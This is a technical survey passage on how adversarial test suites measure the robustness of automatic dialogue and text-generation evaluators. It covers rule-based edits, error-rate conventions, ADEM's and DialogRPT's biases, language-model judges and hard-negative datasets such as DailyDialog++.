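| Expected change | Example of a manipulation | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | Replace the response with one from another conversation | The score rises or stays the same |
| Equal | Paraphrase the response in natural wording | The score rises or falls |
| No higher | Replace a word with a synonym that already occurs in the context | The score rises |

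"No higher" applies to manipulations with an uncertain effect. A synonym may fit as well as the original word or slightly worse, so an unchanged score and a lower one are both acceptable.

A suite needs both "lower" and "equal" items because an evaluator can pass either kind without judging quality. One that scores every response 0.5 passes every "equal" item and fails every "lower" item. Khalid and Lee found something close to this in three models of user satisfaction with task-oriented systems, which failed at least 93% of each kind of "lower" item and at most 10% of each kind of "equal" item. Conversely, an evaluator might detect the traces that automatic editing leaves, such as odd synonyms, and score any edited text 0. It would pass every "lower" item, and only the "equal" items would reveal this fault.

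"Equal" items are harder to make because a small edit can easily change what a response means. Leiter, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation*, tried automatic attack methods on machine translation evaluators and concluded that the methods do not preserve meaning well enough to reveal the limits of good evaluators. If an edit changes the meaning for the worse, a lower score is correct, but the suite records it as a failure.

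### Counting failures

The simplest summary of n "lower" items is the mean drop:

D = (1/n) Σ dᵢ

A few large drops can hide many small rises in this average. The alternative is to count the pairs that the evaluator ranks wrongly:

E = (number of items with dᵢ < 0) / n

This formula excuses ties, although a tied score has not fallen as it should. Replacing < with ≤ makes every tie a failure.

Many tiny score differences are meaningless, so some studies set a minimum meaningful difference δ. A score counts as lower if d > δ, higher if d < −δ, and unchanged otherwise. The error rate is the share of scores that rose or stayed the same on "lower" items, the share that rose or fell on "equal" items, and the share that rose on "no higher" items. Raising δ makes "equal" items easier to pass and "lower" items harder, so adjusting δ cannot improve both error rates.

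Five invented "lower" items show how much depends on the rule:

| Item | Original response | Adversarial response | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.82 | −0.02 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.61 | −0.01 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

The mean score falls from 0.730 to 0.576 on the adversarial responses, as it should, but the whole drop of 0.154 comes from item 5, and the median drop is zero. The adversarial response scores higher in items 3 and 4 and ties in items 1 and 2, so the failure rate is 40% if ties count as passes and 80% if they count as failures. With a tie threshold of 0.05, items 3 and 4 also become ties, so the evaluator never prefers the adversarial response, but it still fails to score it lower in four of the five items.

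The last two findings are compatible because the first concerns bias and the second insensitivity. The evidence for bias is the share of scores that rose, which is 0% with the threshold. A single error rate combines bias and insensitivity, so the separate shares of scores that fell, stayed the same and rose are more informative. For example, DialogRPT's error rate in Khalid and Lee's tests was about 90% both when they repeated words within a response and when they copied the other speaker's answer into it. Ties made up 57% for repeated words but only 17% for the copied answer, so the evidence of bias is much stronger for copying.

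He et al. use a more lenient rule, under which an evaluator fails only if a whole set of damaged texts scores no worse than the undamaged set. For nearly all the evaluators they tested, this means comparing two averages, and the evaluator in the example would pass. Even a small drop in score counts as a pass. When they replaced each summary with a sentence claiming to be a really good summary, UniEval's overall score fell from 0.864 to 0.838, so it passed even though the sentence summarised nothing. A longer sentence that also claimed to be coherent, consistent and relevant scored 0.905, higher than the original summaries, so UniEval failed.

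The choice of δ needs a justification too. Khalid and Lee start from the evaluator's mean score on human responses and take the smallest change from it that a t-test would call significant at the 5% level. In an ordinary one-sample t-test, this is about

δ ≈ 2s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of the scores and n is their number. If s is 0.2, then δ is 0.04 with 100 scores and 0.004 with 10,000. The threshold therefore shrinks as the sample grows, although the size of a difference that matters in practice stays the same. It indicates when a shift in the average is detectable, which is a different question from whether a change in one response's score is important.

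Thresholds also cause trouble at the bottom of the scale. If an evaluator cannot score below 0 and gives the starting response 0.03, no adversarial response can lower the score by more than 0.05, so the evaluator is certain to fail the item whatever the manipulation. DialogRPT's score of 0.05 for "What about six?" is low enough to make this a practical concern.

### The error rate of a guess

An evaluator that assigns scores at random, with no ties, is equally likely to score r or r′ higher, so it ranks half of the pairs wrongly on average. An error rate well above 50% on "lower" items therefore means that the evaluator systematically prefers the adversarial responses.

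Small samples make this comparison less reliable. Khalid and Lee used 100 items for each kind of manipulation in each dataset. With a sample of that size, an evaluator that guesses at random will usually have an error rate between 40% and 60%, so a rate of 45% is no evidence that an evaluator can detect the damage.

A random evaluator's error rate depends on how the suite treats ties and on the threshold δ. If the evaluator gives whole-number ratings from 1 to 5, as prompted evaluators often do, it ties on a fifth of the pairs. It then fails 40% of "lower" items if ties don't count as failures and 60% if they do. If its scores are instead spread evenly between 0 and 1 and δ is 0.05, a rise larger than δ and a fall larger than δ each have a probability of (1 − δ)²/2, or about 45%. The evaluator then fails 55% of "lower" items, 90% of "equal" items and 45% of "no higher" items. In this case,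 an error rate of 50% is better than chance on "lower" and "equal" items but worse than chance on "no higher" items.

However, an evaluator with an error rate of 50% may be biased rather than guessing. If half of the adversarial responses were longer than the originals and half were shorter, an evaluator that only counts words would fail half of the "lower" items, with an error rate of 100% on the longer responses and 0% on the shorter ones. To find a bias, researchers have to split the items by the suspected feature before counting errors.

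### Comparing the drop with a human one

The rules so far check whether a score fell, but not whether it fell far enough. A spelling mistake should lower a response's score less than a complete change of subject. *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (Sai, Dixit and colleagues, 2021) therefore compares the drop in an evaluator's score with the drop in human scores. It introduces 34 templates for altering text and uses them to test 25 evaluators across six tasks, including dialogue.

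Each template targets one quality, such as fluency or relevance, because people's ratings of different qualities are often only weakly correlated. Some dialogue templates lower quality by inserting nonsense, repeating a phrase or an earlier turn, negating something the speaker said before, or replacing the response with a random one or with "I'm sorry, can you repeat?" Others make changes that preserve quality, such as replacing "delicious" with "tasty", "we are" with "we're" or "2 hours" with "two hours". Sai and colleagues require only that the score not drop after these changes, so a rise does not count as a failure.

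With both human ratings H and evaluator scores F on a scale from 0 to 1, the checklist score is

s = [H(c, r′) − H(c, r)] − [F(c, r′) − F(c, r)]

Fifteen annotators gave each template a penalty from 0 to 10 for how much it alters a text. Sai and colleagues divided the penalties by 10, averaged them and subtracted the average P from 1 to get the human rating of the altered text. Since an unaltered text has no penalty, the formula reduces to

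s = d − P

An s of zero means the drop in the evaluator's score equals the human penalty. If the penalty for the manipulation in the five-item example were 0.8, the mean drop of 0.154 would give s = −0.646, and the evaluator would be reacting far too little. If a harmless synonym has a penalty of 0.1 and the evaluator's score drops by 0.5, then s = 0.4, and the evaluator overreacts. Averaging s over several templates can hide both faults, because positive and negative values cancel.

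The annotators agreed quite well. When Sai and colleagues split them at random into two groups, the groups' average penalties had a Kendall correlation of 0.79. But each template has one penalty, which applies to every item made from it. "I'm sorry, can you repeat?" is a poor response to a clear request for a taxi and a sensible one to a garbled message, but it gets the same penalty in both cases.

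One of the study's main findings on dialogue is that no evaluator reacted sufficiently to generic responses such as "ok" and "thanks". Sai and colleagues explain that the annotators penalised these heavily because a system that produces them frequently is undesirable. An evaluator that receives one context and one response has no information about how often the system produces "thanks". The gap between the human penalty and the evaluator's drop in score therefore arises partly because the annotators were judging the system's overall behaviour and the evaluator was scoring a single response.

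The checklist score also depends on the evaluator's scale. Leiter and colleagues point out that some evaluators, such as BERTScore, use only a narrow range of values. An evaluator whose scores all lie between 0.7 and 0.9 can never show a drop of 0.8, even if it ranks every pair correctly. Stretching its scores to the full 0 to 1 range would multiply its mean drop by five without changing the order of any pair. Counting correctly ranked pairs without a threshold avoids this problem but ignores whether the drop is large enough.

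### Judging each response separately

Some tests judge each score by itself instead of comparing scores within pairs. *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining* (2020) uses five relevant responses, labelled 1, and five adversarial irrelevant ones, labelled 0, for each context, and measures how often an evaluator's verdict matches the label. This requires a cut-off between the two verdicts. With a cut-off of 0.5, the evaluator in the five-item example classifies all five originals correctly but only one of the five adversarial responses, an accuracy of 60%. An evaluator that gives relevant responses 0.4 and irrelevant ones 0.1 orders every pair correctly but gets only half of the labels right, because both scores fall below the cut-off.

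Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Achilles' Heel of NLG Evaluators*, count a failure only if the evaluator's score is far from a trusted score G. Their rule has two parts:

- A good response scored too low: G > τ₁ and G − F > τ₂.
- A bad response scored too high: G < τ₁ and F − G > τ₂.

The threshold τ₁ separates good responses from bad ones, and τ₂ is the smallest gap between the trusted score and the evaluator's score that can count as a failure. For example, let τ₁ be 50 and τ₂ be 30 on a 100-point scale. If a response has a trusted score of 20, an evaluator score of 60 is a failure, but a score of 45 is not. The rule also covers good responses that an evaluator scores too low, an error that a suite made only of damaged responses cannot detect.

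The trusted score is the average of eight ratings from another language model, so the failure count depends on that model's judgment. Chen and colleagues also checked by hand whether the responses were as good or bad as the model had rated them. Another weakness is that a constant error can produce failures. If an evaluator scores every response 35 points higher than the trusted model does, every bad response in this example counts as a failure, even though both rank the responses in the same order.

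### Graded damage

A single pair tests one step down in quality. He and colleagues also apply the same kind of damage in several amounts and require the score to fall each time. Cutting the last 20% of a text loses more than cutting the last 10%, so it should lower the score further. They measure the amount of damage with a noise ratio:

(1/|H|) Σ Levenshtein(h′, h) / length(h)

Here H is the set of original texts, h is one of them, and h′ is its damaged version. The Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. If edits are counted in words, deleting two words from a ten-word text gives a ratio of 0.2.

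He et al. rightly call this a crude measure, because inserting "not" changes one word and can reverse the meaning, while removing three articles does much less harm. Comparing different amounts of the same kind of damage avoids most of this problem.

An evaluator is less likely to pass a graded test by guessing. If it assigns random scores to an undamaged text and five increasingly damaged versions, the six scores have a 1 in 720 chance of falling in the right order, compared with 1 in 2 for a single pair.

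Most evaluators passed most of the tests, but several failed when He and colleagues cut off the ends of texts. One was BERTScore, which combines precision (how well the words of a text match a reference) and recall (how well the text covers the words of the reference). Truncating summaries lowered recall but raised precision, and the combined score did not fall. He and colleagues suspect that summaries of the same article resemble each other more at the beginning than at the end, so cutting the end removes the words that match worst. Every evaluator passed the same test on a translation dataset where texts and references were nearly identical, so a pass on one dataset may not carry over to another. An evaluator that passes every test is also not necessarily the best choice. BLEU passed all the translation tests, although newer evaluators agree better with people.

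*LLM as a Meta-Judge* (Eigler, Libovický and Hurych, 2026) uses a language model instead of editing rules to rewrite reference texts at six levels of damage, from 0 for a harmless paraphrase to 5 for severe fabrication. An evaluator's result is the Spearman correlation between its scores and the negated damage levels. This is more forgiving than requiring every step to lower the score. If the scores for levels 0 to 5 are 0.90, 0.80, 0.85, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.10, the score rises at two steps, but the correlation is still 0.89.

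Eigler and colleagues then examined whether such tests can replace human ratings. They computed how well each evaluator's scores correlated with the damage levels and with human ratings, then correlated these two sets of results across evaluators. This "meta-correlation" is high if the evaluators that do best on artificial damage also agree best with people. On question answering in Czech and Slovak, it exceeded 0.9 in several set-ups. On summarization, it ranged from 0.04 to 0.83, depending on the model that did the damage. In translation, it reached 0.95 for Czech to Ukrainian, partly because one measure, ROUGE, discarded Cyrillic letters and so was easy to rank near the bottom. It stayed below 0.55 for the other four language pairs.

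Artificial damage can therefore be a good substitute for human ratings in some tasks and a poor one in others. Eigler and colleagues did not test dialogue, and all their evaluators compare a text with a reference. Each task also needs its own damage levels. For dialogue, test designers must decide in advance whether a response that contradicts the speaker's earlier turn is worse than one that changes the subject.

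## Test suites that edit responses by rule

A program can produce adversarial responses in bulk by applying a fixed rule to good responses, such as reversing the word order or inserting "not". Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues used such edits to test ADEM, an early evaluator, in *Re-evaluating ADEM* (2019), two years before Sai's checklist of 34 templates. ADEM also reads a reference response, so its failures don't necessarily carry over to reference-free evaluators, but later suites use many of the same edits.

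### ADEM and its edited responses

Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues (2017), in *Towards an Automatic Turing Test*, collected 4,104 responses to Twitter conversations, some from people and the rest from three dialogue systems, with one human rating from 1 to 5 for each. ADEM's encoder turns the context, the response and the reference response into vectors x, y and z. The score is

F = (xᵀMy + zᵀNy − α) / β

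The first term in ADEM's scoring formula measures how well the response fits the context, and the second compares it with the reference. AutoJudge later used the same formula without the second term. ADEM's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.43 with human ratings on the test set. A version that used only the context reached 0.37, a surprisingly small drop.

Sai and colleagues took Twitter conversations whose last response had an average human rating of at least 4 out of 5. They scored these responses with ADEM, edited them in various ways, and scored them again. The last column shows how often the new response scored higher than the original, where they report it.

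| Response | Mean score | Scored above the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.75 | – |
| Punctuation removed | 2.85 | 64% |
| Words replaced with synonyms | 2.83 | 68% |
| Only nouns, pronouns and verbs kept | 2.80 | 57% |
| Word order reversed | 2.75 | 49% |
| Words shuffled | 2.73 | 47% |
| Some words repeated | 2.70 | 38% |
| Context repeated as the response | 3.03 | – |
| "I'm sorry, can you repeat?" | 2.65 | – |
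| "fantastic! how are you?" | 3.18 | 87% |

People rated some of these edits much lower than others. In samples of 150, they gave responses without punctuation an average score of 4.83, and responses reduced to nouns, pronouns and verbs an average of 2.78. ADEM's averages for the two were 2.85 and 2.80.

Reversing the words of a response raises ADEM's score about as often as it lowers it, which is what random guessing would produce. Word order does affect the score, however. If it didn't, a response and its reversal would get the same score, but the two sets of scores have a Pearson correlation of only 0.52. Sai and colleagues are therefore not quite right to conclude from the shuffled responses that ADEM takes no account of syntax.

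The response "fantastic! how are you?" is a clearer case of bias, since it scored higher than the original response in 87% of conversations, regardless of their subject. Its average advantage was 0.43 on a five-point scale, which is more than the standard deviation of the original scores (0.34). The repeated context also scored higher on average than the original response.

Even a response that matches the reference exactly can score lower than a reversed version of it. For the context "do you want to watch a movie today?", the reference "will it rain tonight?" scored 2.22 when submitted as the response. The reversal "tonight rain it will?" scored 2.37, and another reversal with the question mark at the front scored 2.7.

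Sai and colleagues also trained a dialogue system very briefly, so that its responses would be poor. The evaluator gave these responses an average score of 2.64. When they instead scored the human response with the machine's response as the reference, the average was 2.60, although they argue that a good evaluator should recognise the better response. The formula partly explains the similar scores. If N is symmetric, as it is at the start of training, zᵀNy has the same value whichever of the two responses is the reference.

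One of ADEM's authors later described another weakness on the site ML Retrospectives. A student had used ADEM to score 84 handwritten responses in seven groups. Short responses averaged 3.5 whether they were relevant or not, while the true responses averaged 3.1 and long irrelevant ones 2.7. The author attributed this preference to the training data, in which crowdworkers had kept the human responses as short as possible. Human responses usually got good ratings, so shortness became a spurious feature. Lowe and colleagues had already tried to remove this feature by rebalancing the training data by length, evidently without complete success.

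Each group has about a dozen responses, so the smaller differences mean little. Length alone can't explain why ADEM rated one response highest, since "I will do" is even shorter and averaged only 2.69.

Other evaluators performed better on such edits. *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining* reports that several versions of RUBER and a BERT-based evaluator called DEB did well on most responses altered by rule, while another BERT-based evaluator did poorly on some.

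### Why ADEM's scores stay near the middle

For a fixed context and reference, ADEM's formula reduces to

F = aᵀy − b

where a = (Mᵀx + Nᵀz) / β and b = α / β. The score is linear in the response vector, so a vector halfway between two others gets a score halfway between theirs. This is a real limitation. If two good responses both score 4, any nonsense whose vector lies between them also scores 4.

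Sai and colleagues also attribute the narrow range of scores to ADEM's scoring formula. They measured conicity, the average cosine similarity between each response vector and the mean of all the response vectors. Conicity is 1 if every vector points in the same direction, and it was 0.59 for 200,000 Twitter responses. Earlier research had found high conicity in other models that compute scores by multiplying vectors together, as ADEM does.

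They argue that training gains from moving response vectors closer together. If two responses score s₁ and s₂ and their vectors are a distance m apart, a step of length Δ from the first towards the second changes the score by

Δ (s₂ − s₁) / m

The difference s₂ − s₁ shrinks in the same proportion as m, so the fraction stays constant and depends only on the direction of the step. This contradicts their inference that a smaller m produces a larger change.

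Another problem with the account is that Lowe and colleagues trained the encoder beforehand, as part of a dialogue system, and fitted only M and N to the human ratings. The scoring formula couldn't have pushed the vectors together during the encoder's training. Crowded vectors also don't force the scores together, because M, N and β can magnify small differences. Scores for individual original responses ranged from 1.44 to 4.19.

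Lowe and colleagues explained this more simply by the squared-error loss. Suppose people rate half of a group of responses 1 and the other half 5, and the evaluator can't distinguish the two halves. Predicting 3 for all of them gives an average squared error of 4, while predicting 5 gives 8. An uncertain evaluator therefore minimizes its expected error by predicting scores near the average.

The size of this effect follows from the correlation. The standard deviation of a least-squares prediction equals the standard deviation of the ratings multiplied by the Pearson correlation between the two. ADEM's Pearson correlation was 0.44, so its scores should be less than half as spread out as the human ratings, whatever the shape of its vectors. This explains why the scores cluster near the average, but not why a fixed greeting scores higher than a real response.

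*Designing Precise and Robust Dialogue Response Evaluators* (2020) instead attributes the low variation in scores to the comparison with the reference. It reports that the parts of ADEM and RUBER that use a reference produce scores that vary much less than human ratings. However, the scores from the part of ADEM that uses only the context also vary little. The paper's explanation is that training with the reference term leaves the context term underused, but squared error would reduce the variation in both terms.

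### Khalid and Lee's twelve manipulations

Khalid and Lee's suite aims at faults that are specific to conversation, such as contradicting an earlier turn or repeating the other speaker. They organise the twelve manipulations under coherence, naturalness and interestingness. These are the six for coherence:

| Manipulation | Rule | Expected change | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Substitute a turn from another conversation or a later turn from the same one | Lower | "The craftsmanship is excellent." → "I'm Rose Teller." |
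| Pronouns | Change the person, number or gender of pronouns | Lower | "I saw you hit your brother" → "we saw me hit your brother" |
| Named entities | Substitute another name of the same or a different type | Lower | "all the way to LA?" → "all the way to Chilin?" |
| Co-reference | Substitute another expression for the same person or thing | Equal | "pedro he is sweet" → "pedro pedro is sweet" |
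| Speaker sensitiveness | Put the other speaker's answer in front of the response | Lower | "that sounds very nice" → "i am 5ft and 6in tall. … that sounds very nice" |
| Contradiction | Negate verbs, or change names or references that recur in the context | Lower | "No. He had a mask on." → "I did not see a man come in with a gun." |

Five more target naturalness, and the last targets interestingness:

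| Manipulation | Rule | Expected change | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnatural repetition | Repeat content words or noun phrases | Lower | "bad allergies" → "bad allergies bad allergies bad allergies" |
| Vocabulary diversity | Substitute a synonym that occurs in the context | No higher | "bacon is good" → "bacon is well" |
| Unnatural paraphrase | Substitute synonyms, a quarter of them unlikely ones | Lower | "Let me buy you lunch" → "allow me purchase you luncheon" |
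| Natural paraphrase | Reword lightly with a paraphrasing model | Equal | "awesome! what is second life?" → "What is Second Life?" |
| Entrainment | Substitute a synonym for a word that both speakers have used | No higher | "play any music" → "play any euphony" |
| Dullness | Substitute a generic response or an earlier turn | Lower | "Yes, but I am out of food and milk." → "I don't have a good answer to that." |

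Entrainment is speakers' tendency to adopt each other's words. The manipulation undoes it with synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary that groups words by meaning. A separate program finds expressions that refer to the same thing.

Some examples don't fit the expected change in score well. "pedro pedro is sweet" is worse than the original, so an evaluator should score it lower, but the suite counts a lower score as a failure. In the contradiction example, the adversarial response negates something the same speaker said earlier rather than the original response, and it also doesn't answer the question. Khalid and Lee found that their rules worked in 84% of the items they checked by hand.

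Each manipulation has 100 items from each of four datasets: DailyDialog, PersonaChat, Reddit and MultiWOZ. In MultiWOZ, people make bookings and look up information.

Besides DialogRPT, Khalid and Lee tested Pang and colleagues' scores for coherence, fluency and logical consistency. The fluency score uses GPT-2 without the context, and the logical consistency score uses a model trained to detect contradictions between sentences. They tested the fluency score only on the naturalness manipulations and the consistency score only on the other seven. The last evaluator is the model of user satisfaction with task-oriented systems.

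### Where the evaluators failed

These are the error rates in per cent, in the order DailyDialog / Reddit / PersonaChat:

| Manipulation | DialogRPT | Pang coherence score |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 30 / 13 / 40 | 46 / 50 / 47 |
| Pronouns | 48 / 66 / 55 | 8 / 49 / 20 |
| Named entities | 60 / 64 / 74 | 49 / 41 / 53 |
| Co-reference | 56 / 32 / 45 | 3 / 58 / 74 |
| Speaker sensitiveness | 98 / 91 / 89 | 1 / 4 / 0 |
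| Contradiction | 78 / 72 / 87 | 26 / 47 / 51 |
| Unnatural repetition | 86 / 90 / 91 | 2 / 5 / 1 |
| Vocabulary diversity | 14 / 8 / 8 | 0 / 2 / 6 |
| Unnatural paraphrase | 42 / 42 / 53 | 0 / 15 / 0 |
| Natural paraphrase | 44 / 35 / 41 | 87 / 33 / 89 |
| Entrainment | 62 / 59 / 67 | 46 / 59 / 23 |
| Dullness | 48 / 53 / 47 | 78 / 90 / 86 |

DialogRPT and the coherence score differed most on speaker sensitiveness. Putting the other speaker's answer in front of the response fooled DialogRPT in 89% to 98% of cases and the coherence score in at most 4%. The difference was nearly as large for repeated words.

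DialogRPT's training partly explains this. Gao and colleagues mention that examples of excessive repetition could be added to the random and machine-generated bad examples, but they did not include any. A model that has learned to tell real responses from random ones can easily learn to treat words shared with the context as a good sign.

However, the test doesn't separate copying from length. The two manipulations that raised DialogRPT's score most often both lengthen the response, and Gao and colleagues found that longer Reddit comments tend to get slightly more feedback. A control item could put an unrelated sentence of the same length in front of the response. If DialogRPT's score rose just as often, the cause would be length. If it rose only for the copied answer, the cause would be the overlap with the context.

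The coherence score has a different weakness. It failed 78% to 90% of the dullness items because generic responses are common and GPT-2 therefore gives them a high probability. It also failed most of the natural paraphrases on DailyDialog and PersonaChat, which hardly change the meaning. Its excellent results on damaged wording therefore reflect a strong sensitivity to wording, even when the change is harmless, rather than a general ability to recognise bad responses.

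DialogRPT's error rate of about 50% for dullness may combine two opposite tendencies. The items include generic responses, which its Reddit training should make it score low, and repeated earlier turns, which have the kind of overlap it seems to score highly. Separate error rates for the two types would show whether the tendencies differ.

DialogRPT failed on 72% to 87% of contradictions. Pang's consistency score, which uses a model trained to find contradictions, failed on only 29% to 33%. Khalid and Lee take results like this as a reason to combine several specialised evaluators rather than rely on one overall score. But specialisation did not help the fluency score, which failed on 80% to 99% of the unnatural repetitions and 88% to 100% of the unnatural paraphrases, far more than the coherence score did.

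Khalid and Lee attribute this to GPT-2's training on whole conversations, which leaves it unprepared for single turns. That explanation seems insufficient, because the fluency score also failed 64% to 88% of the vocabulary diversity items, which an evaluator fails only if its score rises when the text is damaged. A score that rises this consistently contains information about the damage, and reversing its scale would make it quite accurate. Another possible explanation is therefore that the scale runs in the wrong direction.

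The evaluators also tended to make fewer errors on data similar to their training data. Averaged over the twelve manipulations, DialogRPT's error rate was 52% on Reddit, against 56% on DailyDialog and 58% on PersonaChat. The coherence score, which Pang and colleagues had fine-tuned on DailyDialog, averaged 29% there and about 38% on the other two datasets. The advantage is modest, and for DialogRPT it depends heavily on a few manipulations.

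### Preferences and ties

Khalid and Lee report the share of ties only for the two manipulations that fooled DialogRPT most often, and their wording leaves the base of the percentages unclear. For speaker sensitiveness, they write of a 93% error rate "out of which 17% of the adversarial conversations are rated similar". The 93% is the average over the three datasets, but the 17% could refer to all items or only to the failures. The same doubt applies to the 57% of ties for repeated words, where the average error rate is 89%. The table works out both readings:

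| Manipulation | Base of the tie figure | Rose | Tied | Fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker sensitiveness | All items | 76% | 17% | 7% |
| Speaker sensitiveness | Failures only | 77% | 16% | 7% |
| Unnatural repetition | All items | 32% | 57% | 11% |
| Unnatural repetition | Failures only | 38% | 51% | 11% |

On either reading, DialogRPT's score rose about eleven times as often as it fell when the response began with a copied answer, which is strong evidence of bias. With repeated words, the main problem is insensitivity, because the score most often stayed the same, but it still rose about three times as often as it fell.

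For contradictions, Khalid and Lee don't report the ties, so DialogRPT may score contradictory responses higher or just fail to detect the contradiction. If it scores them higher, copied words could again be the reason. The adversarial response "I did not see a man come in with a gun" repeats almost all of an earlier turn.

The user satisfaction evaluator is an extreme case of insensitivity. It learned to classify turns by their ratings from 1 to 5, and its basic version gave nearly every original and adversarial response the same score. Khalid and Lee also tried a finer score, the average of the five ratings weighted by their predicted probabilities:

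F = Σ k P(k), for k from 1 to 5

The results hardly changed. The problem has been attributed to skewed training data. If 80% of the training turns are rated 3, for example, a classifier can be right 80% of the time by always predicting 3. *Metaphorical User Simulators for Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2022) confirms that most turns in the dataset express fair satisfaction. To correct for this, it makes turns with other ratings ten times as likely to appear in training.

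An evaluator whose score never changes has no preference between responses, though Khalid and Lee call this a bias. Its results do help show how they counted ties. A constant score should pass every "no higher" item, and this evaluator failed at most 2% of the vocabulary diversity items. Yet it failed 95% to 100% of the entrainment items, which should follow the same rule. Khalid and Lee therefore probably counted ties as failures for entrainment, as they did for "lower" items. If so, DialogRPT's failure rate of 59% to 67% on entrainment also includes ties and is weak evidence of whether it prefers odd synonyms.

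### Shapley values

Error rates show which edits fool an evaluator but not which words in the response are responsible. To study this, Khalid and Lee estimated Shapley values for DialogRPT on the DailyDialog items. Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Here they divide the response's score among its words.

Let v(S) be the score when only the words in the set S are visible and the rest are masked. The Shapley value of a word is the average amount by which revealing it raises the score, over all the orders in which one could reveal the words. For a response of two words A and B, this is

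φ(A) = ½ [v(A) − v(∅)] + ½ [v(A, B) − v(B)]

Suppose the score is 0.1 with both words masked, 0.3 with only A visible, 0.2 with only B visible and 0.7 with both visible. Then φ(A) = ½ (0.2 + 0.5) = 0.35 and φ(B) = ½ (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.25. The two values add up to 0.6, which is the score with both words visible minus the score with both masked.

A response of 20 words has over a million possible sets of visible words, so Khalid and Lee used an approximation called Kernel SHAP. It scores a sample of masked versions and fits a linear model to those scores. The model has one weight for each word, which estimates that word's Shapley value. Kernel SHAP normally replaces hidden words with words from other texts, but Khalid and Lee used a mask token to measure the effect of a word's absence.

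Khalid and Lee then normalised the values, using the lowest and highest across all words, and added them up. If an edit changed only some words, they compared the total for the new words with the total for the words replaced, and if it changed the whole response, they compared the totals for the two responses. The ratio of the adversarial total to the original was at least 1 for almost every manipulation. In the contradiction example, "did not see" got high values compared with the rest of the response. Khalid and Lee say this proves that DialogRPT does not understand how negation contradicts the context.

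That conclusion is too strong. An evaluator that correctly penalised the contradiction would also have to depend heavily on "not". It matters whether the word raises or lowers the score, but normalisation obscures this by moving the zero point. After normalisation, a word with a high value may have raised the score, or only lowered it less than the other words did.

If normalisation puts all values between 0 and 1, every additional word can only increase a response's total. Five words with a value of 0.5 add up to 2.5, and eight add up to 4, so a longer adversarial response gets a ratio of 1.6 even if none of its words is more important. Without normalisation, the totals for two whole responses would differ by about as much as their scores, so comparing them would only repeat what the scores already show.

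Masking also adds uncertainty because GPT-2, the basis of DialogRPT, was not trained on text with masked words. DialogRPT's scores for such text may therefore not reflect how it scores ordinary responses. Khalid and Lee masked words only in the response. A contradiction depends on both the response and the context, so a test for it would have to mask the contradicted turn as well and check whether the effect of "not" changes.

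If their signs are kept, Shapley values could still show whether the copied answer itself raises DialogRPT's score or whether the words after it get higher values when the answer precedes them. They would not explain why DialogRPT acquired the preference. Khalid and Lee suspect that it saw too few examples of bad conversation in training, but testing that would require retraining it with such examples.

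### The same manipulations on language models

Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effectiveness of Large Language Models*, applied seven manipulations of the same kinds to seven language models of the time. Newer models appear in Vasselli and colleagues' 2025 benchmark. Zhang and colleagues counted a success only if the score fell by more than a threshold, 0.3 for a random response and 0.2 for the other edits. These are the success rates of four of the models, in per cent:

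| Manipulation | PaLM 2 | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA-2-Chat-13B | Baize-v2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random response | 62.3 | 39.1 | 42.9 | 4.3 |
| Contradiction | 52.9 | 10.2 | 52.9 | 21.4 |
| Repetition | 12.7 | 13.9 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Unnatural paraphrase | 30.7 | 45.1 | 6.5 | 1.4 |

Repetition was again the hardest to catch, and the best of the seven models had a success rate of 13.9%. These figures are not comparable with Khalid and Lee's error rates, because a correct but small drop in score counts as a failure here. A low success rate is therefore not evidence that a model scores repetitive responses higher.

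Baize's relevance scores had an average Pearson correlation of 0.48 with the reference ratings, which came partly from people and partly from GPT-4, yet Baize caught only 4.3% of the random responses. This is most likely because its scores vary too little to fall by 0.3, even when they correctly fall.

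## Irrelevant responses written to look relevant

A hard negative is a complete response that shares words or a topic with the context but does not fit it, whereas a rule-based edit damages a good response. Hard negatives are a natural test for evaluators trained to separate real responses from random ones, such as the retrieval part of USR and the unreferenced part of RUBER.

### How random negatives teach overlap

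In one DailyDialog conversation, a speaker claims to do 30 push-ups a minute and calls it "a piece of cake". The other speaker thinks that's impossible. The first asks, "You mean 30 push-ups?" and the other answers, "Yeah!" The table shows how many content words in each of three possible responses also occur in this context, counting "push" as a match for "push-ups".

| Response | Kind | Shared content words |
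|---|---|---|
| "Start your timer, here we go." | Good response | 0 of 3 |
| "Push up the window and look out for a minute" | Hard negative | 2 of 4 |
| "When do you want to move in?" | Random negative | 0 of 2 |

An evaluator that scores responses only by the share of words they have in common with the context ranks the hard negative first, at 0.5, and gives both the good response and the random one 0.

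Training on random negatives encourages an evaluator to accept any response that shares a content word with its context, because this rule usually works. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of real responses share a content word with their context and only 5% of random ones do. On an equal mix of the two, the rule is right in ½ (80% + 95%) = 87.5% of cases, so subtler features can add little accuracy. If hard negatives replace the random ones and 90% of them share a word with the context, the rule is right in only ½ (80% + 10%) = 45% of cases.

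Gupta, Tsvetkov and Bigham (2021) give this account of the problem in *Synthesizing Adversarial Negative Responses for Robust Response Ranking and Evaluation*. They add that real dialogue systems tend to produce responses that resemble the context, so overlap with the context is least informative where developers most need an evaluator. The quality of a response in those cases depends on whether it has the right tense, comes from the right speaker or contradicts something.

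### DailyDialog++

*Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining* introduced DailyDialog++ to test for this weakness. The dataset has 19,071 contexts from DailyDialog with five relevant responses each, and 11,429 of the contexts also have five hard negatives, which are irrelevant responses written to look relevant. For each context, two or three annotators each wrote up to three responses. Their relevant responses had to be at least eight to ten words long, and they had to avoid short generic ones such as "Okay".

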